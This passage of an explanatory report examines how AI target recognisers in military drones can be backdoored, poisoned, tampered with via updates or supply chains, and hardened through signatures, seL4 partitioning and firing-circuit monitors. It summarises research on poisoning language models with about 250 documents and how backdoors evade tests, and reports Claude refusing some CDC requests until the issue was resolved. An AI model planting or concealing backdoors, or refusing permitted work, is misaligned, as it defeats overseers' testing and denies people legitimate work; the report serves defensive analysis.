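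Reese and colleagues report that backdoors "remain dormant during normal testing". Teams found ways to screen for them, though a method that worked on images often failed on language. Removing a backdoor proved harder. Attempted repairs reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean, and how to remove a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved. An army that discovers a backdoor may therefore have to discard the recogniser and train another, which is quick only if the army still trusts its data and its base model.

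The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to use the grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger. The radar recogniser described in the previous section, which relied more on the ground than on the vehicle, had learned such a shortcut. These accidental backdoors make sabotage hard to prove, because an investigator who finds that a recogniser fails whenever a certain object is in view can't tell from this alone whether somebody planted the fault or the training pictures happened to produce it.

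### How much poison is enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger collections safer. If the attacker had to poison one picture in a thousand, they would need to poison 100 pictures in a collection of 100,000, but 100,000 in a collection of 100 million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest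 had trained on far more clean text. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The backdoor in the main experiments was simple, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish. A backdoor that changes one label under particular conditions might need more examples or fewer. The figure of 250 also isn't direct evidence about pictures. Still, a large collection of pictures may also be unsafe even when only a tiny share of it has been tampered with.

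An attacker also has to get the poisoned examples into the collection. Anyone can publish a web page that a language model may later train on, but few outsiders can add a labelled picture to an army's archive. Military collections are probably much smaller than the text used for language models, so a few hundred poisoned pictures would make up a larger share and might be easier to notice. But because of secrecy, far fewer people are likely to look at the pictures.

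### Has anyone found a poisoned military recogniser?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned recogniser in a military weapon. The TrojAI report warns of a threat to national security, but its main example, a poisoned system for detecting computer intrusions, is hypothetical. DARPA's statement that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings covers poisoning too.

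This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most kinds of sabotage, because a drone that ignores a carrier due to a backdoor looks like any other drone that missed its target, whereas a bomb in a factory leaves wreckage. To find the backdoor, an investigator would need the drone's recording of the scene and a copy of the model, and would have to think of running the model on the recording. Even then, an army that found a backdoor would probably classify the discovery, partly to keep it from the attacker.

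An attacker might decide against poisoning because it has to be prepared months or years before a battle, and the trigger has to be in the right place when the weapon arrives. Jamming and decoys work even against weapons that nobody had a chance to sabotage. A backdoor is more attractive to a state that already has someone inside a supplier and can wait.

### Software packages, chips and pagers

The tampering with Ultralytics in December 2024 is the closest public case in vision software. Ultralytics is the company behind YOLOv8, the family of detectors that includes the Swedish test drone's recogniser. Attackers got a program that mines cryptocurrency into official releases of the software package that developers use to train and run such detectors. They tampered with the automated process that builds each release, so users who installed the package normally received the malicious version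 even though the public source code was clean. Two more tampered releases followed within days.

The attackers seem to have wanted money, and there is no public evidence that any weapon maker installed the tampered releases or that anyone altered a recogniser. Users soon noticed the cryptocurrency mining because it makes a processor work hard. A few changed lines in the training code would have used no noticeable power and might have escaped attention for much longer. Signed software lets a computer check where a file came from, but it would help only if the supplier signed the package before the tampering, because a package altered before signing would still carry a valid signature.

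Both sides in Ukraine also depend on commercial chips. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone used a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the same commercial family as the board in the Swedish drone. Many companies help make and deliver a chip, including the designer, the factory, the firm that mounts it on a board and several distributors. None of them would need to know anything about target recognition to make the chip fail at a chosen time.

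Making a chip mislabel tanks would be much harder. The designer sells the same chip to makers of delivery robots and factory cameras and can't know which model each customer will run. Any change in the design would go to every customer, giving thousands of engineers a chance to notice it. A distributor with a consignment for one drone maker could do it more easily, by tampering with those boards alone, most easily with their built-in software. Nobody else would receive a copy to examine.

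The pager attacks in Lebanon show how much damage a state can do, even without AI, by tampering with equipment before its enemy receives it. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded almost at once, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel, whose prime minister later acknowledged the operation, had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because Israel could track mobile phones, but Israel controlled the supplier.

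The pagers Israel sabotaged worked normally until they received a signal, just as a backdoored recogniser works normally until its trigger appears. But each pager contained a physical charge that a careful enough search could have found, and Israel had to get the altered devices to the right buyer. The maker of a poisoned base model can copy it for free, offer it to everybody and wait to see who uses it, though this leaves the maker little control over who is harmed.

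### Attacks through model updates

A saboteur can also corrupt the recogniser through an update after the weapon has entered service. Hackers came close to this when they broke into the servers behind Russia's "1001" drone firmware, though they did not alter the firmware itself. If they had sent out a poisoned recogniser instead of false messages, they might have done more damage and attracted less attention.

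Retraining in the field also lets an attacker reach the shared model through a single weapon. In a common method, each device trains its own copy of the model and sends the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. If 20 drones contribute equally, one captured or hacked drone has a twentieth of the influence. But if the server accepts changes of any size, that drone can send one large enough to outweigh the other 19. If the raw pictures stay on the drones, nobody at the server can inspect the ones that led to a suspicious change.

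Letting a drone label its own new pictures and then learn from them would add a further risk. If an enemy disguises a carrier well enough for the drone to label it "tractor", that mistake becomes a training example, and the retrained model may be more likely to repeat it. A person who checks the labels can break this cycle, but checking slows down retraining, and speed is the main reason to retrain in the field.

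An attacker may also benefit from blocking an update. If the update fixes a known weakness, every drone that doesn't receive it keeps that weakness, and jamming the connection is much easier than forging a model.

### Could a vendor alter or disable a deployed model?

In 2026 two American courts considered what a supplier might do to its own AI. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with Claude, a language model, but refused to lift restrictions on its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in March by designating the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Claude isn't a target recogniser, but the same question would arise with any company that supplies one.

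According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or alter the model's behaviour during a military operation. He also feared that the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be left with a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with backdoors.

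Anthropic replied that it hands the model over to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then has no access to it. The delivered model can't change on its own, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. The only updates are newly trained models that completely replace the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each one before anyone may use it. The main evidence was a statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who was not a neutral witness. But the government submitted nothing to contradict him and relied on his description of the testing.

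By the ruling on 27 August 2026, the government had largely dropped the claim of continuing access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostile statements in the press. The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the law in question concerned covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

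The evidence rules out the possibility that Anthropic could switch off a delivered model during a battle, but not that a supplier could plant a backdoor before delivery. The judge noted that the Pentagon had never explained why its own tests would fail to find hidden biases. The Pentagon could have cited TrojAI's findings as part of an explanation, since a backdoor stays dormant in ordinary tests. But that argument applies to every vendor of such a model, and the government had given no indication that Anthropic intended to plant a backdoor.

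The Pentagon's conduct didn't fit its stated fears very well. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Hegseth also allowed up to six months to remove Claude. The delay is easier to defend than the email, because if a model can't change after delivery, the copy already in use is less of a worry than the next version.

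The Pentagon won the other case on 25 September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law also covers a supplier who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority read these words as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges wrote that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that the company might have noble intentions, and they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a more narrowly worded law.

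This reasoning applies even without access after delivery. The majority said the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design the model not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern has some factual basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. But the Pentagon used a different version with fewer restrictions, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on its military use existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcement.

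Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing terms the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that a developer that can send out software updates could now count as such a risk. If so, the label would fit almost every company that maintains a recogniser, so it would no longer help a buyer tell a saboteur from an ordinary supplier.

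Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). At that point the September ruling still stood, and the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it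 in their defence work.

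## Is a weapon safer with a human in charge, or with no link at all?

If a weapon has no datalink in flight, an attacker has no signal to jam and can't send it forged commands, but its owner can't call it back either. A Russian drone of this kind, with no antennas, killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### The case for cutting the link

Once a drone without a communications link is in the air, an attacker can't reach it with jamming, a replayed message or a hijacked operator's terminal. Encryption and authentication can protect a link, but a stolen key or a programming error can defeat them.

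A drone that transmits nothing can also pass unnoticed, because most Ukrainian drone detectors listen for control signals, according to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who tracks Russian drones, warned that a detector would no longer save people.

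Having no link protects a drone only during flight. Somebody has to load the recogniser, the map and the list of targets before launch, so a poisoned model or a tampered update works just as well without a link. If the drone uses satellite navigation, an attacker can still spoof its position. Decoys and adversarial patches may work better, because nobody is looking at the picture.

### The case for keeping it

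Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the danger of a weapon by the damage it could do before a person can correct it. That damage depends on the weapon's warhead and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes. With no link, nobody can correct the weapon until its mission ends.

Operators can stop a weapon from repeating a mistake, but Scharre doesn't claim they will prevent the first one, since they may learn of a failure only after it has happened. That ability matters much more for an aircraft full of bombs than for a drone with one warhead, which can make only one mistake, though identical drones can repeat it.

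A person can sometimes prevent even the first mistake. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes recognition software that labelled a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. People saw the error and nobody died. Armies therefore have a reason to keep a link even if they disregard civilians, because it can protect their own soldiers.

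### The strike of 6 July 2026

The drone, a small, cheap Russian aircraft called a Molniya, dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software chose the exact target, probably propane tanks, on arrival.

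The missing antennas don't prove this, because a drone without them could fly a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The contents of the drone's unencrypted computer are better evidence. Ukrainian experts could read the code and view stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to hold its course. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, concluded that the developers had trained the system in virtual reality to track particular objects.

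Nearly all of this comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photograph was its own, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Mediafax reported that a Molniya recovered around the start of July had a different board, the FlyCore FC-202, so either the drones vary or somebody misidentified a part. Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, said that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. The evidence for autonomous targeting is good, but no neutral party has published a check of the code.

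Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun to deploy autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in the region. Ukraine has tested such weapons too. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who says that ten fully autonomous quadcopters went out near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed two Russian soldiers. Ukraine's rules now prohibit full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

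In Zaporizhzhia, an operator with a datalink and live video might have steered the drone clear of the wall or noticed people nearby. The link would also have let the operator call the drone off, but if the investigators are right, Russian operators had already chosen a petrol station in a city as the destination, so they may not have wanted to.

### What a captured drone gives away

The enemy may recover the computer from any drone that lands without exploding. Beskrestnov has asked Ukrainians to tell him or their commanders if they find one, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026).

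If defenders can read the drone's computer and find propane tanks on its target list, they know to cover the tanks, move them or set up dummies. The terrain pictures show which areas the drone was expected to cross. A working copy of the recogniser would be more useful than either, because the defenders could use it to attempt a white-box attack. They could also use it for trial and error, by filming a tank under different nets and keeping the net that works. The published accounts mention code and pictures, but not whether Ukraine recovered a working model or tested anything against it.

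Cutting the link makes this problem worse, because a drone that decides alone has to carry the recogniser and the target list. A drone that sends video to an operator can leave both at the base. It does carry radio keys, and if many drones share a key, one capture could expose all of them to forged commands. But its owner has a better chance of learning where it came down. The owner of a drone with no link may never find out that it landed intact, and so may keep launching others with a recogniser the enemy has already studied.

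### A thousand copies of one flaw

Scharre warns mainly about weapons that run the same software. A flaw in one is probably in all of them, so he argues that a military has to account for the damage that every weapon of that type could do at once. In one of his examples, which involved no enemy, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, and all their onboard computers shut down. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing hadn't revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

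Separate faults and a shared flaw can produce the same average number of failures, so the average doesn't show which risk an army faces. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones. If each has its own 1 per cent chance of failing, perhaps because of a bad solder joint, the expected number of failures is ten (1,000 × 0.01). If there is instead a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw disables every drone, the expected number is also ten.

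| | Separate faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 20 or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

If 1,000 drones each have a separate 1% chance of a fault, the number of faulty drones will nearly always be close to ten, with a standard deviation of about three (the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). A commander can allow for that by launching a few extra drones, but extras don't help against a shared flaw because they have it too.

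A deliberate attack is worse than the table shows. The 1 per cent is the chance that the flaw exists. A captured drone is a good place to look for it, and an enemy who has found it can wait to use it until it would do the most harm.

Identical software has an advantage in testing. A test that exposes a shared flaw in one drone exposes it in all 1,000, while testers must check each drone separately for bad solder joints. This helps only with flaws that ordinary tests can reveal, and a backdoor is designed to escape those tests.

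An army can also limit the damage without a link to the drones. If it launches them in 20 waves of 50 and checks the results after each, it may lose 50 drones to a shared flaw instead of 1,000, as long as somebody can see the failure from outside. Or it could give half the drones a different recogniser. If the two recognisers' flaws were unrelated, the chance of losing the whole fleet would fall from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, though the chance of losing at least half would rise to about 2 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because recognisers trained on similar pictures tend to have similar weaknesses.

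A link helps if a recall arrives in time, but the link can also be a flaw that all the drones share. If a recall saved 80 per cent of the drones whenever the common flaw appeared, the expected loss from that flaw would drop from ten drones to two. If attackers also had a 0.8 per cent chance of seizing the whole fleet through the link, that would add eight drones, bringing the expected loss back to ten. This calculation leaves out the drones that jamming would stop, which may be the largest group of losses in Ukraine.

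### Would a person notice a false target?

Automation bias means relying on software more than its accuracy justifies, while algorithm aversion means rejecting it when it is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft with the help of advice.

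People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator trust AI more than no course would, although the study compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone.

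*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

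In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. Those figures appear to include trials with correct advice. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed the advice in 8.3 per cent of trials, or about one in 12, and the public in 18.2 per cent.

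The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. The researchers counted any unchanged answer as a rejection and, judging by the number of trials, seem to have included people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that this measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

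The one-in-12 rate is encouraging, since a weapon with no reviewer would act on every one of those errors. But the experiment was easier than real work. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst often sees the software's label first. The advice was also wrong often enough to keep people alert. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate, and armies want consistently accurate aids.

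Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials, against 4.6 per cent). Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests are informative, but a backdoored recogniser would also pass its tests and so be trusted just as much.

The study couldn't show what people do when software fails to report something, because every recommendation concerned an aircraft already on the screen. An attacker who hides a carrier from a recogniser relies on that kind of error.

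Past accidents provide evidence for both answers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system's tracking and identification functions had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and technical failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice then favoured the automated settings. No attacker was involved, but a false label planted by one could have got through in the same way.

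Telling operators to distrust their software isn't a safe remedy for trusting it too much. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

### When the attacker controls the screen

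The philosopher David Danks argues in IEEE Spectrum that changes that fool an image recogniser seldom fool people, so a person should stay involved. He adds that the person helps only if they can examine the evidence. Software that analyses images on the sensor may discard the original picture, and even if the picture is kept, an analyst may not have time to look at it.

The argument fails if an attacker controls what the analyst sees. In the American tests described earlier, one team took over the operators' terminals. An intruder with that access could show last week's picture of a tank beside today's coordinates for a bus depot. Even a careful analyst would see a tank and approve the strike. Scharre makes the same point in a footnote, where he assumes that operators have enough information to make an informed decision and aren't giving "pro forma approval".

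How much a reviewer can catch depends on where the attack takes place.

| Attack | What reaches the reviewer | Can the reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A patch that changes a label | The real picture with a wrong label | Often, if the picture is clear |
| A good decoy | A real picture of a dummy | Sometimes |
| A patch or backdoor that hides a target | No report | Only by watching the full video |
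| Spoofed position | The right picture in the wrong place on the map | Only by comparing landmarks |
| Control of the terminal | Whatever the attacker chooses | Not from that screen |

A second reviewer helps against a hijacked terminal only if the pictures reach that reviewer by a separate route. If one compromised server feeds both screens, both reviewers will see the same false pictures and reach the same wrong conclusion.

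### Which design for which threat

The drones in Ukraine whose software takes over for the last few hundred metres already combine the two approaches. A person sees the target before the software locks on, and jamming the link after that doesn't stop the attack. The operator cannot recall the drone during this last part of the flight, but can until then.

The hardest choice is what the weapon should do if it loses its link before anyone has picked a target. If it gives up, a jammer can stop every weapon within range, but if it looks for a target by itself, an enemy with a jammer can choose when to remove human control. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukraine's Security Service says that the drones in its 2025 raid on Russian bombers would switch to AI navigation along a planned route if they lost the signal, and set off their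 warheads when they identified a designated target. That is easier to justify at a military airfield than over a city street.

| Main threat | Design that copes best | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A person picks the target, then the weapon finishes alone | Recall in the last part of the flight |
| Forged commands or a hijacked terminal | No link in flight, or one that accepts only an order to abort | Changing the target after launch |
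| Patches and decoys | Live video to a trained reviewer | Exposure to jamming and detection |
| A flaw shared by the fleet | A recall link, launches in waves or more than one recogniser | Slower attacks, more to maintain |
| Capture | Recogniser and target list kept at the base | Dependence on a link |

An abort-only link deserves more attention than it seems to get. An attacker who forged the abort command could waste the weapon but couldn't aim it at anything, and the owner could still stop a fleet that had started to fail. Jamming would block the link, so the owner would again have to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal.

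A weapon that never had a link is safest where nothing else resembles its target. A recogniser trained to find propane tanks, for example, will find them in any city. Scharre thinks that militaries could lawfully use autonomous weapons against military vehicles or under the sea, where no civilians are present and with tight limits on time and area.

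## How can the platform and its links be hardened?

Most weapons will keep a communication link, and even a drone that flies without one gets its recognition software and target list from a computer on the ground. Engineers protect both routes with several defences, each of which leaves gaps for the others to cover. In the best public test of one of these defences, professional hackers had full control of the software that ran an unmanned helicopter's camera but couldn't reach its flight controls.

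### What each defence stops

Much of the chain depends on digital signatures. The developer's computer reduces a file to a short fingerprint, which changes if any part of the file changes. It then uses a private key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. The weapon checks the signature with a matching public key. An enemy who extracts the public key from a wreck can't use it to sign anything.

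A start-up check uses digital signatures to control which software the weapon's computer runs. When the power comes on, a small program in permanent memory checks the next program's signature before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the flight and camera software.

The recogniser needs its own signature because a trained model is a file of numbers, not a program. If the platform checked only the signatures of programs, an attacker could replace the model and the check would still pass. The detection threshold, target list and boundary of the permitted area need signatures for the same reason.

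| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up check | Altered programs | Flaws in the genuine programs; break-ins after start-up |
| Signed model and settings | A swapped recogniser or a changed threshold | A backdoor planted before signing |
| Authenticated, encrypted link | Eavesdropping; forged or replayed commands | Jamming; stolen keys; a hijacked terminal |
| Keys the owner can revoke | Further use of a captured weapon's keys | The time before the owner learns of the capture |
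| Anti-tamper hardware | Quick extraction of keys and the recogniser | A well-equipped laboratory with time to spare |
| Walls between programs | An intruder's move from the camera to the flight controls or firing circuit | False reports sent through a permitted channel |

A secure link gives little protection if the platform's software components are not isolated from one another. In a video that DARPA showed at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, hackers entered an ordinary quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its camera. Without having to break the encryption, they overwrote the keys that protected the link and flew the quadcopter back to their own base, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON* (2021).

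### One update, from the developer to the drone

Suppose a developer finishes version 8 of a recogniser for drones that run version 7. Engineers shrink the model to fit the drone's computer and test the result. A separate machine, which holds the private key, signs the file's fingerprint together with the version number. The file then travels through an update server and a tablet at the launch site. The drone checks the signature and version number before storing the file, and checks the signature again at every start-up.

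| What reaches the drone | Signature | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine version 8 | Valid | Newer | Accepts |
| Version 8, altered on the server | Invalid | Newer | Refuses |
| Genuine version 5, with a known weakness | Valid | Older | Refuses |
| Version 8, with a backdoor from training | Valid | Newer | Accepts |
| Forged version 9, signed with the stolen key | Valid | Newer | Accepts |

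Hackers who broke into the server, as happened with Russia's "1001" firmware, could block version 8 but couldn't get an altered copy past the signature check. The check wouldn't catch changes made before signing.

The version number stops an attacker from sending out an old file with a known weakness, but it makes a stolen key more damaging. Once the drones have accepted a forged version 9, they will refuse the owner's genuine version 8 as out of date. The owner can sign a version 10, but the thief can then sign a version 11, and so on until the owner replaces the drones' public key. Requiring two signatures, from keys kept in different places, would force the thief to steal both.

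Retraining at the front makes the private key harder to guard. If the platoon or company computer that retrains Scaleout's model also signs the new version, an enemy raid could capture the key. If headquarters signs the new version instead, the update has to wait for a connection. A middle option would be a field key that only one company's drones accept and that expires after a few days, so a thief could corrupt dozens of drones rather than thousands.

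### After a capture

Radio keys are more sensitive than the public key because the drone and its operator often share the same secret. Anyone who extracts a key that many drones share can forge commands to all of them. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to the captured drone, and the owner can set the network to reject messages that use that key.

Drones that relay one another's messages may need to share a key. If one is captured, the owner has to send a new key to all the others, and any drone out of contact will keep accepting the old one. Keys that expire after one mission limit the damage even if nobody notices the capture.

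Anti-tamper hardware is meant to keep the enemy from extracting anything from a captured drone. The drone encrypts its files, and a protected chip holds the key and erases it if somebody opens the case. The Russian Molniya's computer lacked this protection. Even with this protection, a drone has to decrypt its recogniser to use it, so the key must be on board during the flight, and a laboratory with several captured drones may eventually extract it. An operator could instead load the key just before launch into memory that goes blank when it loses power, though this wouldn't help if the drone landed with its battery still connected.

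Ground robots have this problem too. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), an engineer says the Throwbot 3, a small scouting robot that soldiers and police throw into dangerous places, is vulnerable to being "commandeered, carried off, and dissected". His company is modifying it to protect its control link and data.

### The HACMS tests

The best public evidence for isolating programs from one another comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers used formal methods (mathematical ways of proving what software can and can't do) on several vehicles, including a quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

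*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recounts that before the HACMS work began, a red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the helicopter, but according to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team quickly got into its computers and from there into its flight controls.

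The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was free of the memory errors that hackers commonly exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked authentication. They also proved that every valid message that reached the drone would eventually reach the motors.

DARPA then gave the red team six weeks to break in by radio, and the team failed. The testers weren't allowed to touch the drone, but they had all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and finished programs (Cofer, 2018).

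For the next, harder test, engineers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into two partitions. seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, and it controls which memory and devices each program can use. One partition held the security-critical code, including communication with the ground, and the other held unproved camera software running on Linux. The red team received administrator's rights in the camera's partition and could run any code there. It destroyed the camera software but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA later repeated the attack on Little Bird in the air, with two test pilots on board, and got the same result.

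DARPA claims that nobody has hacked the system to this day. Air Force Magazine reported that DARPA invited all comers to try hacking the quadcopter at DEF CON in 2021, and none succeeded. In Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), the red team credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end.

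The testers had found a way to make one aircraft leave its geofence, the software boundary meant to contain it. They had also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software modelled its braking poorly. In both cases, the specification didn't match what the designers wanted. Other flaws remained in the communications, because DARPA had put much of communications security outside the programme. Draper Laboratory doesn't report an escape from the camera's partition, so these findings don't undermine the result for partitioning.

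That result is less reassuring for a weapon with a recogniser. Little Bird could fly without its camera software, but in an autonomous weapon that software picks the target. An intruder confined to the camera's partition couldn't steer the weapon, but could report a bus as a tank.

### What a proof covers

The main proof of seL4 shows that the system's roughly 10,000 lines of code do what their specification describes. Further proofs show that one program can't read or change another's data without permission, or interfere with the other's access to resources. The proofs cover every possible sequence of inputs, which testing can't do.

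A proof that software is correct holds only if its assumptions are true. CompCert, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, came with a proof that its translations were correct, but according to Fisher and colleagues, a researcher still found bugs in an unproved part and in the description of the hardware. HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Researchers are still trying to prove that programs on seL4 can't leak information through the timing of their actions, according to the seL4 Foundation.

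Proofs about the software also don't stop it from carrying out harmful orders. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS didn't consider commands that look harmless but make the drone fail. If an attacker has taken over the operator's terminal, the proven guarantee that every valid message reaches the motors also covers valid messages from the attacker.

None of these proofs covers whether the recogniser's labels are right. An engineer can define "this program never writes to that memory" exactly and then prove it, but nobody can write a comparable definition of which pictures show an armoured carrier. That is why engineers train recognisers on examples. A greyscale patch of 35 by 15 pixels has about 10¹²⁶⁴ possible versions, but the number isn't the obstacle, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases if somebody can state what should happen in each.

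Engineers can prove that the computer does the recogniser's arithmetic correctly and that no other program changes the answer before it reaches the firing circuit. Both proofs could hold even if the recogniser misidentifies a target, for example by giving a tractor a score of 0.95 for "armoured carrier".

### A monitor on the firing circuit

Designers can limit the harm from a wrong label by putting a much simpler program between the recogniser and the firing circuit. This monitor lets a firing signal through only if the weapon is inside the permitted area, the time limit hasn't passed and, where the rules require it, an operator has approved the target. It doesn't process images, so it can be short enough to prove correct. It should run in its own partition or on its own chip, so that someone who hacks the camera software can't change it.

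HACMS tested a monitor of this kind, which enforced a geofence. In the last demonstration, malware could not make Little Bird leave its zone, whether it arrived on a camera or a maintenance worker loaded it. The violation the red team found on an aircraft shows how such a monitor can still fail. Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology works on "shielding", in which a monitor blocks a system's unsafe actions. In CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), she says shielding's central assumption is an accurate model of the surroundings.

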